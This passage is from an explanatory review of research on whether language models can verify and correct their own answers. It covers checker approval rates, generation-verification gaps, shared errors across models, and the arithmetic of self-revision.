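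A larger experiment found clearer signs of misplaced trust. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people predict hiring decisions with advice from an AI. In the second half, the researchers gave participants each candidate's personality rating, the most important factor, and told them that the AI did not have it. People who saw only the AI's recommendation agreed with it 77.3% of the time. Those who also saw its reasoning agreed 81.3% of the time if the reasoning was brief and 81.7% if it was long. The personality ratings improved accuracy in every group, but by 18.2 points without visible reasoning and 15.0 with the long version. These effects are modest, and agreeing with the AI more often was sensible in the first half, when it had the same information as the participants. But the reasoning remained persuasive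 after people had learned that it left out the most important factor.

Readers also have trouble noticing what a chain leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed 800 people an AI's moral judgment and reasoning about a scenario with an image, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants flagged 69.0% of the chains with an inserted contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the chains that had no error. A confident tone made them less likely to spot errors, and their trust in the system closely followed whether they agreed with its verdict.

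Moral questions are an extreme case, since they often have no agreed answer to test the reasoning against. But missing steps were the most common error when Park and colleagues examined unaltered chains from six models that work with images.

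## Checking an answer as a separate ability

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false claims. This is the best support so far for the third premise, that someone will notice a mistake in the steps. But a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. To judge how far to trust a model's approval, we also need to know how often it accepts correct answers.

### What approval is worth

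Two rates describe a checker, whether it is a model, a person or a program. One is the share of right answers it accepts, $a$. The other is its false acceptance rate, $f$, which is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a share $r$ of the answers are right to begin with, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an accepted answer is right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{ra}{ra + (1-r)f}$$

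Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them right, and two checkers each accept 95% of the right ones. The lenient checker also accepts 71% of the wrong ones, and the strict checker accepts 10%.

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 760 | 142 | 84% |
| Strict | 760 | 20 | 97% |

The lenient checker's approval raises the chance that an answer is right only from 80% to 84%. Its rejections are also weak evidence, since 40 of the 98 answers it rejects are right. Its verdicts are correct 82% of the time, compared with 80% for a checker that accepted everything.

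Approval is also weaker evidence on hard questions. If only 20% of the answers were right, 30% of those the strict checker approved would still be wrong.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) turns this calculation into a measure called verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. It is about 4 percentage points for the lenient checker and 17 for the strict one. The paper proposes verifier gain as an estimate of how much a system improves if it keeps generating answers until the checker accepts one. In tests with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per question, it predicted the actual improvement well.

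This estimate can be too optimistic. If a model gets some questions wrong every time, trying again only gives the checker more chances to accept a wrong answer. A checker with a 10% false acceptance rate will accept one after about ten attempts on average, if its verdicts are independent. For those questions, the check helps only if the system stops trying and abstains.

### When checking is easier than answering

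A checker that knows no more than the model that answered can still be useful if checking is easier than answering. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap.

A computational gap exists when finding a solution takes much more work than checking one. Checking a completed Sudoku only requires looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box, while filling in the grid may take a long search. Software tests and proof checkers rely on the same difference. An aesthetic gap exists when a model can recognise better writing than it can produce, though this is hard to measure because people disagree about which writing is better.

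A factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still say yes when asked if it is Canberra. For a language model, the two tasks also differ in form, since it gives a verdict by choosing between yes and no but writes an answer by choosing a sequence of tokens from its whole vocabulary. Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap in the models they tested, which failed to produce names that they then picked out from a list.

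To find out how factual gaps arise, Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text contained only paraphrases of each fact. They then tested whether each model could name the cure, accept the right cure and reject a wrong one.

Every model learned to verify the invented facts before it could generate them. At some points in training, a model could verify them well above chance but generate almost none. This gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout in the smallest Phi-4 model. During later training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

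To update a fact, the researchers rewrote the training sentences with a new answer and continued training. The models soon gave only the new answer to open questions, but when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. The simple explanation is that the new sentences gave no indication that the old answer had become false. News reports have the same shortcoming, since an article about a new chief executive rarely includes a note that every earlier article naming someone else is out of date.

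These experiments used small models and short, repetitive sentences, so Davidson and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. They asked the models about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, because people write about some of these more than others. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and 12% of the wrong ones. If a score had an even chance of being right, the model's approval would raise that chance to 87% by Bayes' rule, so the model is a useful checker.

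Suppose two friends disagree about the score of one of these games and one of them is right. If the model's verdicts on the two scores are independent, it will accept only the right score 70% of the time, only the wrong score about 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

More reasoning did not improve this ability much. At higher reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's overall accuracy as a checker stayed about the same, but it answered yes more often to both right and wrong statements. Gemini 3's bias toward yes decreased. Abstention did not carry over from answering to checking. The small GPT-5.4 Nano declined most open questions about thinly covered facts, but it still marked proposed answers to them as right or wrong.

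A checker's accuracy depends heavily on which wrong answers it is given. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". They found a realistic case in the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. The models were better at rejecting another song from the top ten than a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later. This resembles the multi-verse state, although a song from a neighbouring week is also a more plausible mistake.

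Lu and colleagues are less hopeful about checking facts. They tested 37 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of problems. Checking brought the largest gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics, and smaller ones on problems that draw on science, social science or everyday knowledge. They conclude that checking an answer to these knowledge-based problems takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

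The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Most of the knowledge datasets that Lu and colleagues used are multiple-choice, so answering already only requires recognizing the right option, which leaves little for a checker to add. Their checkers also judged answers that models had given, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves. A model's own wrong answers may be much harder for it to reject, since they were plausible enough for it to give.

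Judging an answer is not always easier than producing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites research in which models were better at writing a software test's expected result than at deciding which of several proposed results were correct.

### Errors that the checker shares

Checking an answer helps only if the checker can get right what the first attempt got wrong. In one example from *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model had to find the mistake in a solution that gave 7 + 2 + 20 as 30. The model rechecked the sum, wrote that 9 + 20 is 30, and missed the error.

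The most detailed study of this problem is *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It tested six open vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model first answered a question. Then, in a new session, it was given the image, the question and its own answer, and judged whether the answer was correct.

On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, with rates ranging from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. The balanced accuracies that Jin and colleagues report, which average a model's accuracy in judging right and wrong answers, imply that the models accepted a little over 80% of their right answers, compared with 95% in the example above. If an answer had an 80% chance of being right, approval from such a checker would raise that chance to only about 82%.

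To test whether the models were simply lenient with everyone, Jin and colleagues had each model judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying where an answer came from. They collected 122,364 verdicts and adjusted for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how convincing its mistakes are. Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher than for other models' errors. If a model accepted half of the others' wrong answers, those ratios would mean it accepted about 70% to 90% of its own.

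A general preference for answers in a familiar style probably accounts for part of the effect. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models also favoured their own right answers, but the preference was 7 percentage points stronger for wrong ones. Most of that difference came from Gemma 4, and three of the six models showed no clear difference.

Jin and colleagues tested whether wrong answers could be caught by hiding the first answer, having the model start again, and comparing the two answers. The method worked poorly. The new answer repeated the original error, or was compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases, and only about 8% of the new answers were correct. The comparison passed about 90% of wrong answers, more than asking the model for a verdict did.

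Directing the models to the relevant part of the image didn't reliably help either. On a subset of questions with a known region of interest, the researchers marked that region or cropped the image to it. The models then accepted fewer answers, but they were not clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phi-4-Multimodal's verdicts were especially uninformative. When the researchers showed it pairs of different answers to the same question, it accepted both in 73% of cases, and in 63 of 68 cases where one answer was yes and the other was no.

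### Testing one observable difference

Jin and colleagues concluded that a checker needs an observation that would come out differently if the answer were wrong. They built a procedure called MirageCheck around this idea. It re-examines only answers that the model has already accepted, and it uses the same model in a separate session for each step:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer.
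2. Without seeing the image, it compares the two answers and writes a neutral question about what the image would have to show to decide between them.
3. It answers that question from the image, without seeing either of the two answers.
4. It reads the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports.

The model keeps the first answer only if it picks that answer in the last step. Suppose the first answer places a mass in the left lung and the second places it in the right. The neutral question might be which side of the image the mass is on. The second answer helps decide what to look for but does not count as a vote.

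MirageCheck cut the average false acceptance rate to 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method. It also rejected more right answers, accepting about 62% of them by the reported averages. At these rates, its approval would raise an answer's chance of being right from 80% to about 86%, compared with 82% for the plain check. Some of the fall in false acceptance could have come from rejecting more answers of every kind, so Jin and colleagues ran a control on one of the sets, withdrawing the same number of acceptances at random. Balanced accuracy fell slightly in the control but rose by almost 8 points with MirageCheck.

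The gain is real but modest, and the procedure took about nine model calls per question on two of the sets. It also has less evidence of an error when the second attempt repeats the first mistake, which usually happened when the answer was wrong.

Another experiment supports the underlying idea more directly. Models had to say whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the top or bottom half. With no coordinate, they answered correctly 48% of the time. When given one true coordinate of the region's centre, they answered correctly 57% of the time if it settled the question and 44% of the time if it was the irrelevant one.

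But 57% is a very poor score for a model that has just been given the deciding fact, which is a reason not to apply these numbers to stronger systems. All six models were small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Medical images are also especially hard. In a comparison of five models, false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 percentage points lower on everyday images. The 71% figure describes small models reading medical scans, and a current large model checking a paragraph of text may do far better.

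The tendency to share errors is much more general. Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own text answers, somewhat more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of unrelated ones. A model accepted more of another model's wrong answers when their solutions were more similar.

More accurate models accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers as correct. Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest models had already checked their work while answering, so any remaining mistakes were ones the same model had already missed. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in 1–2% of those from two older model families.

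Using a different model to check an answer helps, but its errors won't be fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions with three wrong options, where two models that are both wrong would choose the same one a third of the time by chance. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were each more than 90% accurate on share prices, but failed together over twice as often as expected by chance.

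### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

To correct an answer, a model has to recognize that it is wrong, find the faulty step, and replace that step. It can succeed at one of these tasks while failing at another.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, were among the first to measure finding reasoning errors and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the five, human annotators marked the first mistake in each chain. The annotators needed no special expertise and agreed almost perfectly.

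Finding the first faulty step was much harder for the models. GPT-4, the best of the five tested, correctly identified that step, or the absence of one, in only 52.9% of cases. Asking about each step separately caught more mistakes but also produced more false alarms in chains without errors.

Finding a faulty step also doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. In one word-sorting chain, PaLM 2 left "hypochlorite" out of an intermediate list but put it back in the final list, which was correct. Tyen and colleagues tested counting an answer as wrong whenever its chain had a reported mistake. For two thirds of the combinations of model, puzzle and prompt, this scored worse than calling every answer wrong, partly because in most of the sets, 85% of the answers were wrong.

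In the correction test, PaLM 2 was given the location of the first mistake. It discarded that step, generated a different one and continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting from a randomly chosen step corrected only 5–22%, so the location mattered. "Can correct them" is a generous description, because most wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model was given the right place to restart.

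The procedure also spoiled up to 11% of the answers that had been right despite a faulty step. Those percentages are rough, since most of the puzzle sets had only 45 right answers. Tyen and colleagues point out that the overall effect depends on the model's initial accuracy. At the rates they measured for tracking objects, a model that started at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, and one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

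Detection has improved greatly since then. *OPV* (2025) reports that most models trained for long reasoning can detect whether solutions in ProcessBench contain a mistake, with F1 scores, which combine missed errors and false alarms, above 90%. ProcessBench is a set of mathematics solutions with the first error marked, and most of the open models still had trouble locating that error. The benchmark is now fairly easy, because its solutions come from models without reasoning training, which tend to make simpler mistakes.

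Locating a mistake is harder partly because it may become visible only several steps after it was made. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) introduces a checking method that treats where a mistake becomes visible and where it was made as separate questions. On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, the method located the first error in 68–81% of flawed solutions, depending on the model, and correctly passed 91–95% of flawless ones.

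Park and colleagues showed people and six vision-language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same kinds of altered reasoning. For both groups, missing steps were the hardest errors to detect. A contradiction is visible in the text, but a checker can notice a missing step only by knowing what should have been there.

Recovery from inserted errors is also a poor guide to how models handle their own mistakes. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, the three DeepSeek models were tested on grade-school problems with an inserted error, and in 55–78% of all cases they gave the right final answer despite a wrong chain. When their own unaltered chains reached a wrong conclusion, the reported figures imply that they recovered only 7–11% of the time.

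*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured how well models detect and repair their own mistakes. Three older models each attempted 500 of the more complex problems from GSM8K and gave 346 wrong answers in total. Li then asked each model whether its solution was correct and, separately, to check the solution and fix any errors. In a third condition, Li also gave the model a hint about where the error was.

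| Model | Wrong answers | Detected | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

A higher detection rate clearly did not mean a higher repair rate. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only a tenth of its wrong answers as wrong but repaired more than a quarter of them, presumably because it solved the problem again and got a different result. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised eight times as large a share of its wrong answers but repaired a slightly smaller share than Haiku did.

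The hints lowered the repair rate for two of the three models. DeepSeek-Chat's repairs rose from 5 to 8 of its 30 errors, although Li writes that the hints hurt all three models. The hints came from the models themselves, so many may have pointed to the wrong step. Tyen and colleagues used the true error locations and saw clear gains. This suggests that a location helps only when it is accurate, but the two studies used different models and repair methods.

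Li also argues that stronger models are worse at correcting themselves because their mistakes are deeper. DeepSeek-Chat was the most accurate of the three models and had the lowest repair rate without a hint. About three quarters of its errors were in logic or in setting up the problem, while 62% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's were miscalculations. The idea is plausible and fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models rarely abandon a misreading of the question. But the models classified their own errors, and with only 30 wrong answers, DeepSeek-Chat's true repair rate could be from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates.

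A larger limitation is that Li tested only answers known to be wrong. Like the 87% from Zhang and colleagues, the detection rates therefore don't show how often a model rejects correct answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 81.5% could reflect either good judgement or a tendency to call solutions incorrect.

The repair rates don't count any right answers that the model would have changed to wrong ones if asked to check them. A user who doesn't know which answers are wrong has to ask the model to check them all. DeepSeek-Chat repaired 5 wrong answers without a hint. It also had 470 right answers, and if it had changed 6 of those to wrong ones, its accuracy would have fallen.

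## Self-correction without external feedback

The fourth premise was that noticing a mistake leads to repairing it. Li's repair rates cover only answers already known to be wrong, so a full test must also count the correct answers that review makes wrong.

### Answer, critique, revise

Intrinsic self-correction means that a model revises its own answer without new information from outside. It usually takes three prompts: one to get an answer, one to get the model's critique of that answer, and one to get a new answer based on the critique. A program can repeat the last two steps any number of times. Some versions skip the written critique.

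Madaan and colleagues raised hopes for this loop in 2023 with Self-Refine, in which a single model alternates between giving feedback on its own output and revising it, without further training. They compared this to how someone might reread "Send me the data ASAP", find it rude and soften it, or how a programmer might get a rough program working before tidying it up.

Tone is easy to judge by rereading a message, but a wrong sum or date can look correct. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) also ask why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the right one in the first place. One possible explanation is the generation-verification gap, meaning that a model may be able to recognise an error it could not avoid. Another is that the first attempt was careless, in which case a better first prompt might help as much as a review.

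### Oracle labels

Two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, had produced large gains on reasoning problems. Huang and colleagues noticed that both used oracle labels, meaning the program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the self-correction loop as soon as the model was right. They repeated the experiments with and without the labels.

The researchers used three sets of questions: the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, 1,221 multiple-choice questions from CommonSenseQA, and 100 HotpotQA questions, which the models had to answer from memory. GPT-3.5 answered all the questions. To save money, the researchers gave GPT-4 a random 200 from each of the first two sets. Each model went through at most two rounds of critique and revision, so a final answer could take five calls to the model instead of one.

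| Model | Question set | First answer | Revised, with oracle labels | Revised twice, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

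Accuracy rose in all six rows with the labels and fell in all six without them. With the labels, accuracy can't fall, because the model never gets a chance to change a right answer. The model can also gain by guessing. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so a model that learns its choice was wrong and picks at random from the rest, then picks again if that is also wrong, will find the right answer half the time. Guessing alone would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

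Guessing can't explain the gain on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers. GPT-3.5 corrected about 35% of its wrong answers there when the program used the labels to choose which answers it should revise. Without the labels, it kept its original answer to 74.7% of the problems, and among the rest it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the model must work out how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but when the next prompt told it to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake in the calculation. That instruction implies that there is a problem to find, which may help explain the sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there often seem somewhat relevant, so a model pushed to reconsider can easily switch to one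 of them.

They therefore tried more neutral instructions on two further models. One asked the model to assume that its answer could be correct or incorrect. Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, still fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K after two rounds. GPT-4 Turbo lost much less. With its best instruction, which asked it to verify its answer and explain, it went from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonSenseQA. Each of these drops is one answer out of 200, so the evidence is that revision neither helped nor harmed the strongest model when the wording was most neutral.

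The GPT-4 results also come from small samples. GPT-4 got 13 fewer answers right on GSM8K and six fewer on HotpotQA. The consistency of the results across models, question sets and prompts is more convincing than any single figure.

### Weak first attempts

Some of the gains from Self-Refine came from a feedback prompt that made the task clearer than the first prompt had. In one task, a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly say that the model had to use all of them, but the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. Madaan and colleagues reported that the share of words used rose from 44% to 67%.

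Huang and colleagues changed the first prompt to tell the model to include all the words. GPT-3.5 then used 81.8% of them on its first attempt, with one call to the model instead of seven. Applying self-correction to these better drafts lowered the share to 75.1%, so the original improvement had come from telling the model what the task required.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, turned such problems into criteria for judging studies of self-correction. To show that a model can improve its answers by its own ability alone, an experiment has to meet these conditions:

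- The same model answers and revises, and has no information during revision that it lacked at first.
- The first answer is the best the model can give with the information available.
- The set-up would work in real use, which rules out an answer key.

Researchers can relax the first condition if they are testing whether outside information helps, but the comparison must still be fair. If a method uses a search engine only during revision, part of its gain may come from the first answer having been written without a search. Giving the model error messages from running its code allows a fairer comparison, because there is nothing to run until the model has written a first version. Researchers who claim that self-correction beats other methods also need to compare it with strong alternatives, such as sampling several answers and taking a vote.

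By this standard, no study published by May 2024 showed a model reliably correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. Kamoi and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the model's critique of its answer rather than to the revision. They make an exception for tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those whose answer is a list the model can check item by item.

Later, more favourable results show why the second condition matters. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested many correction methods on about 100 questions from each of several sets and averaged the results over a range of models. Self-Refine raised accuracy on all six sets where they tried it, by 1.1 to 22.1 percentage points. The largest gain was on GPQA, from 18.6% to 40.7%. But GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. An initial score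 below chance suggests a problem with the first prompt or with how the program read the answers, and fixing either could account for much of the gain.

On GSM8K, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7%, but prompting the models to reason step by step before answering raised it to 92.0%, so step-by-step reasoning could explain the gain. It doesn't explain the gain on the harder problems in MATH, where Self-Refine raised accuracy by 6.7 points and step-by-step prompting lowered it by 2.5. The MATH result is evidence that revision helps, at least with some methods. Several other methods did about as well as Self-Refine, some of them using outside tools, but Reflexion without its usual tools lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 points on five of the six benchmarks. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, whose training already included examples of verification and reflection from DeepSeek-R1, changed little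 on most benchmarks.

### The arithmetic of revision

Two rates describe a revision procedure. The recovery rate, $R$, is the share of wrong answers that it makes right, and the harm rate, $H$, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Suppose a model answers $N$ questions and gets a share $a$ of them right. It has $(1-a)N$ wrong answers, so revision adds $(1-a)N \times R$ right ones. It also has $aN$ right answers, of which revision removes $aN \times H$. Dividing the difference by $N$ gives

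$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)R - aH$$

Revision therefore improves accuracy only if

$$\frac{R}{H} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

A model that starts at 50% accuracy improves through self-correction if it corrects a larger share of its wrong answers than the share of its right answers it changes to wrong ones. At 80% accuracy, the first share has to be more than 4 times the second, and at 95%, more than 19 times. A model at 95% that changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones would have to correct over 38% of its wrong answers to improve.

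Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses this identity to analyse revision by 29 open models. The questions came from GSM8K; BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage; and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Two of the results make an unusually clear comparison:

| | Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K | Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
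| Right before and after | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right, then wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong, then right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong before and after | 708 | 227 |
| Initial accuracy | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

For the smaller model, the identity gives 0.826 × 0.350 − 0.174 × 0.191, or 0.255. For the larger one, it gives 0.107 × 0.350 − 0.893 × 0.054, or −0.011. Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell because it started with many more right answers. If the smaller model had started at 89.3% accuracy with the same two rates, revision would have lowered its accuracy by more than 13 points.

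The 25.5-point gain is weak evidence of how useful revision is in practice, because the first answers were so poor. In the same experiments, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B initially solved only 40.9% of the GSM8K problems, whereas GPT-3.5 had scored 75.9% in 2023. Several reasoning models scored around 90%. The ordinary models were evidently not giving their best first answers, perhaps because they answered without working the problems out. By Kamoi and colleagues' standard, the gain mixes the effect of reviewing an answer with the effect of a second chance to do the problem properly.

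*MatSciBench* (2025) also found the pattern that the identity predicts. It tested self-correction on materials science questions with five models that did not use built-in thinking, and revision made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and by 1.1% on hard ones, where the models had fewer right answers to lose and more mistakes to fix. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the cause was a critique that found a fault where there was none.

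### More rounds

Repeating the loop doesn't remove the problem. If both rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards the level at which the answers gained equal the answers lost:

$$(1-a)R = aH \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{R}{R+H}$$

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives a limit of this kind that doesn't depend on the initial accuracy. Revision moves a model's accuracy toward the limit, whether it starts above or below it. Based on the figures above, the limit is about 65% for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and 86.5% for Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ. The 70B model started at 89.3%, so revision lowered its accuracy.

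An oracle label changes this completely. It makes the harm rate zero, so the limit becomes 100% for any recovery rate above zero. After $t$ rounds, accuracy is

$$1 - (1-R)^t(1-a)$$

If the recovery rate is 20%, for example, each round corrects a fifth of the remaining errors, so a model could reach a perfect score given enough rounds. Experiments that stop revising once the answer is right therefore mostly show that the model can eventually produce it.

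Assuming constant rates makes long loops look more effective than they probably are. The questions a model still gets wrong after a few rounds are likely to be its hardest, so the recovery rate will probably fall.

### Choosing what to revise

The identity gives two ways to get more accuracy from revision, which are to correct more wrong answers or to leave more right ones alone. One way to attempt the second is to reword the instruction. Zhang tested five versions on BoolQ with 11 models, starting from the same first answers each time. One version was neutral, two encouraged the model to keep its answer, and two encouraged it to switch. Average accuracy fell with all five. It fell least with the neutral version, which told the model to double-check but to change its answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Stronger encouragement to switch produced more harmful changes than helpful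 ones, which is a reason to be careful with follow-ups like "Are you sure?"

A very cautious instruction can keep a model from changing correct answers to wrong ones by keeping it from revising at all. On GSM8K, Zhang told OLMo-3-7B to act as a verifier and keep its previous answer unless it could identify a concrete error. The procedure kept all 1,301 answers it could parse, including 768 wrong ones. In about a third of these cases, the model gave no clear verdict and the program kept the answer by default.

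Results varied widely across the 82 combinations of model and question set. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause, while Devstral 2 (123 billion parameters) fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. A score far below 50% on yes-or-no questions suggests a cause other than bad judgement. Zhang counted unreadable answers as wrong, so a model that did not follow the required format in its revision would show a similar drop.

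Some reasoning models gained too. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B corrected 48.1% of its wrong GSM8K answers and changed only 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, for a gain of 6.5 points. However, the model may not have finished reasoning on its first attempt. Zhang found that about half of the first chains from another reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, had reached the 1,024-token limit. Revision under such a limit partly serves as extra time to reason, though this didn't help Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which corrected 27 answers and made 31 wrong.

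Zhang also tried to predict which answers were worth revising. A small classifier looked at features of the first answer, such as its length, its format and the probabilities behind it, and decided whether to run the revision at all. This is harder than spotting likely errors, because a model may be wrong about a question and stay wrong after a second attempt. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, the classifier worked very well:

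| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Keep every first answer | 80.8% |
| Accept every revision | 72.3% |
| Let the classifier decide | 86.0% |

It was much less useful elsewhere. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, it added only 0.6 points to what accepting every revision had achieved. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, it lost the entire 27.6-point gain. When Zhang chose one of the three policies for each combination of model and question set, the chosen policy still did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 cases. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every classifier was tested on questions separate from those used to build it. The approach also needs questions with known answers, which many users won't have.

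### A second look or a second attempt

A revised answer can be better than the first by chance, without the model having found any mistake. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* by comparing revision with answering the question again from scratch. They repeated each condition ten times with five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

Tao and colleagues' main objective test was MalAlgoQA, in which the model sees a mathematics question and a chosen answer, and has to pick which of four explanations leads to that answer. No model did statistically significantly better when it looked at the first attempt than when it started afresh. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse, at 80.9% compared with 82.9%. On TISER, a set of questions about the order of events, Claude did slightly better with revision, at 54.8% compared with 53.0%. Tao and colleagues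 report no significant gain anywhere, but this one is significant by their own test. The gain is small, and one exception among so many comparisons doesn't change the overall result much.

Newer models did no better at revising. In a smaller comparison on MalAlgoQA, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 96.8% to 96.4% after revision, and GPT-5.2's fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. When GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were tested with up to five rounds of revision, the rounds after the first produced almost no improvement.

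On MalAlgoQA, the models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect their mistakes. To find out why this didn't raise their scores, Tao and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right, without revealing the correct option. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would recover 33.3% of its wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 recovered 41.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, but GPT-4o recovered 33.4%, no better than guessing. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B recovered only about 17%, often because they repeated an answer they had been told was wrong or switched to another wrong one.

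This is direct evidence against the fourth premise. Even when given exact information about which answers were wrong, the models failed to correct most of them. The information still raised their accuracy by up to 7.4 points over ordinary revision, largely because they left 97–99.9% of their right answers unchanged.

Crowdworkers did improve under the same procedure, from 83.0% to 88.0% on MalAlgoQA and from 38.2% to 40.0% on TISER. They changed fewer answers than the models did, and a larger share of their changes were improvements. However, their gain doesn't necessarily mean they are better at finding errors, because people get practice at a task and may skim a question the first time.

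Tao and colleagues explain their results with an argument from information theory. A model's first answer comes from the prompt and the weights, so it contains no new evidence about the correct answer. Rereading it therefore can't reduce the model's uncertainty, and only outside information can.

The first half of this argument is right, but the conclusion follows only for a reasoner that has already worked out everything its information implies. A model does a limited amount of computation before it answers, so a second pass can help when the model has the information it needs but hasn't used it properly. For example, a multiplication problem contains all the information needed to find the product, but someone who has guessed the answer can still learn a lot by working it out.

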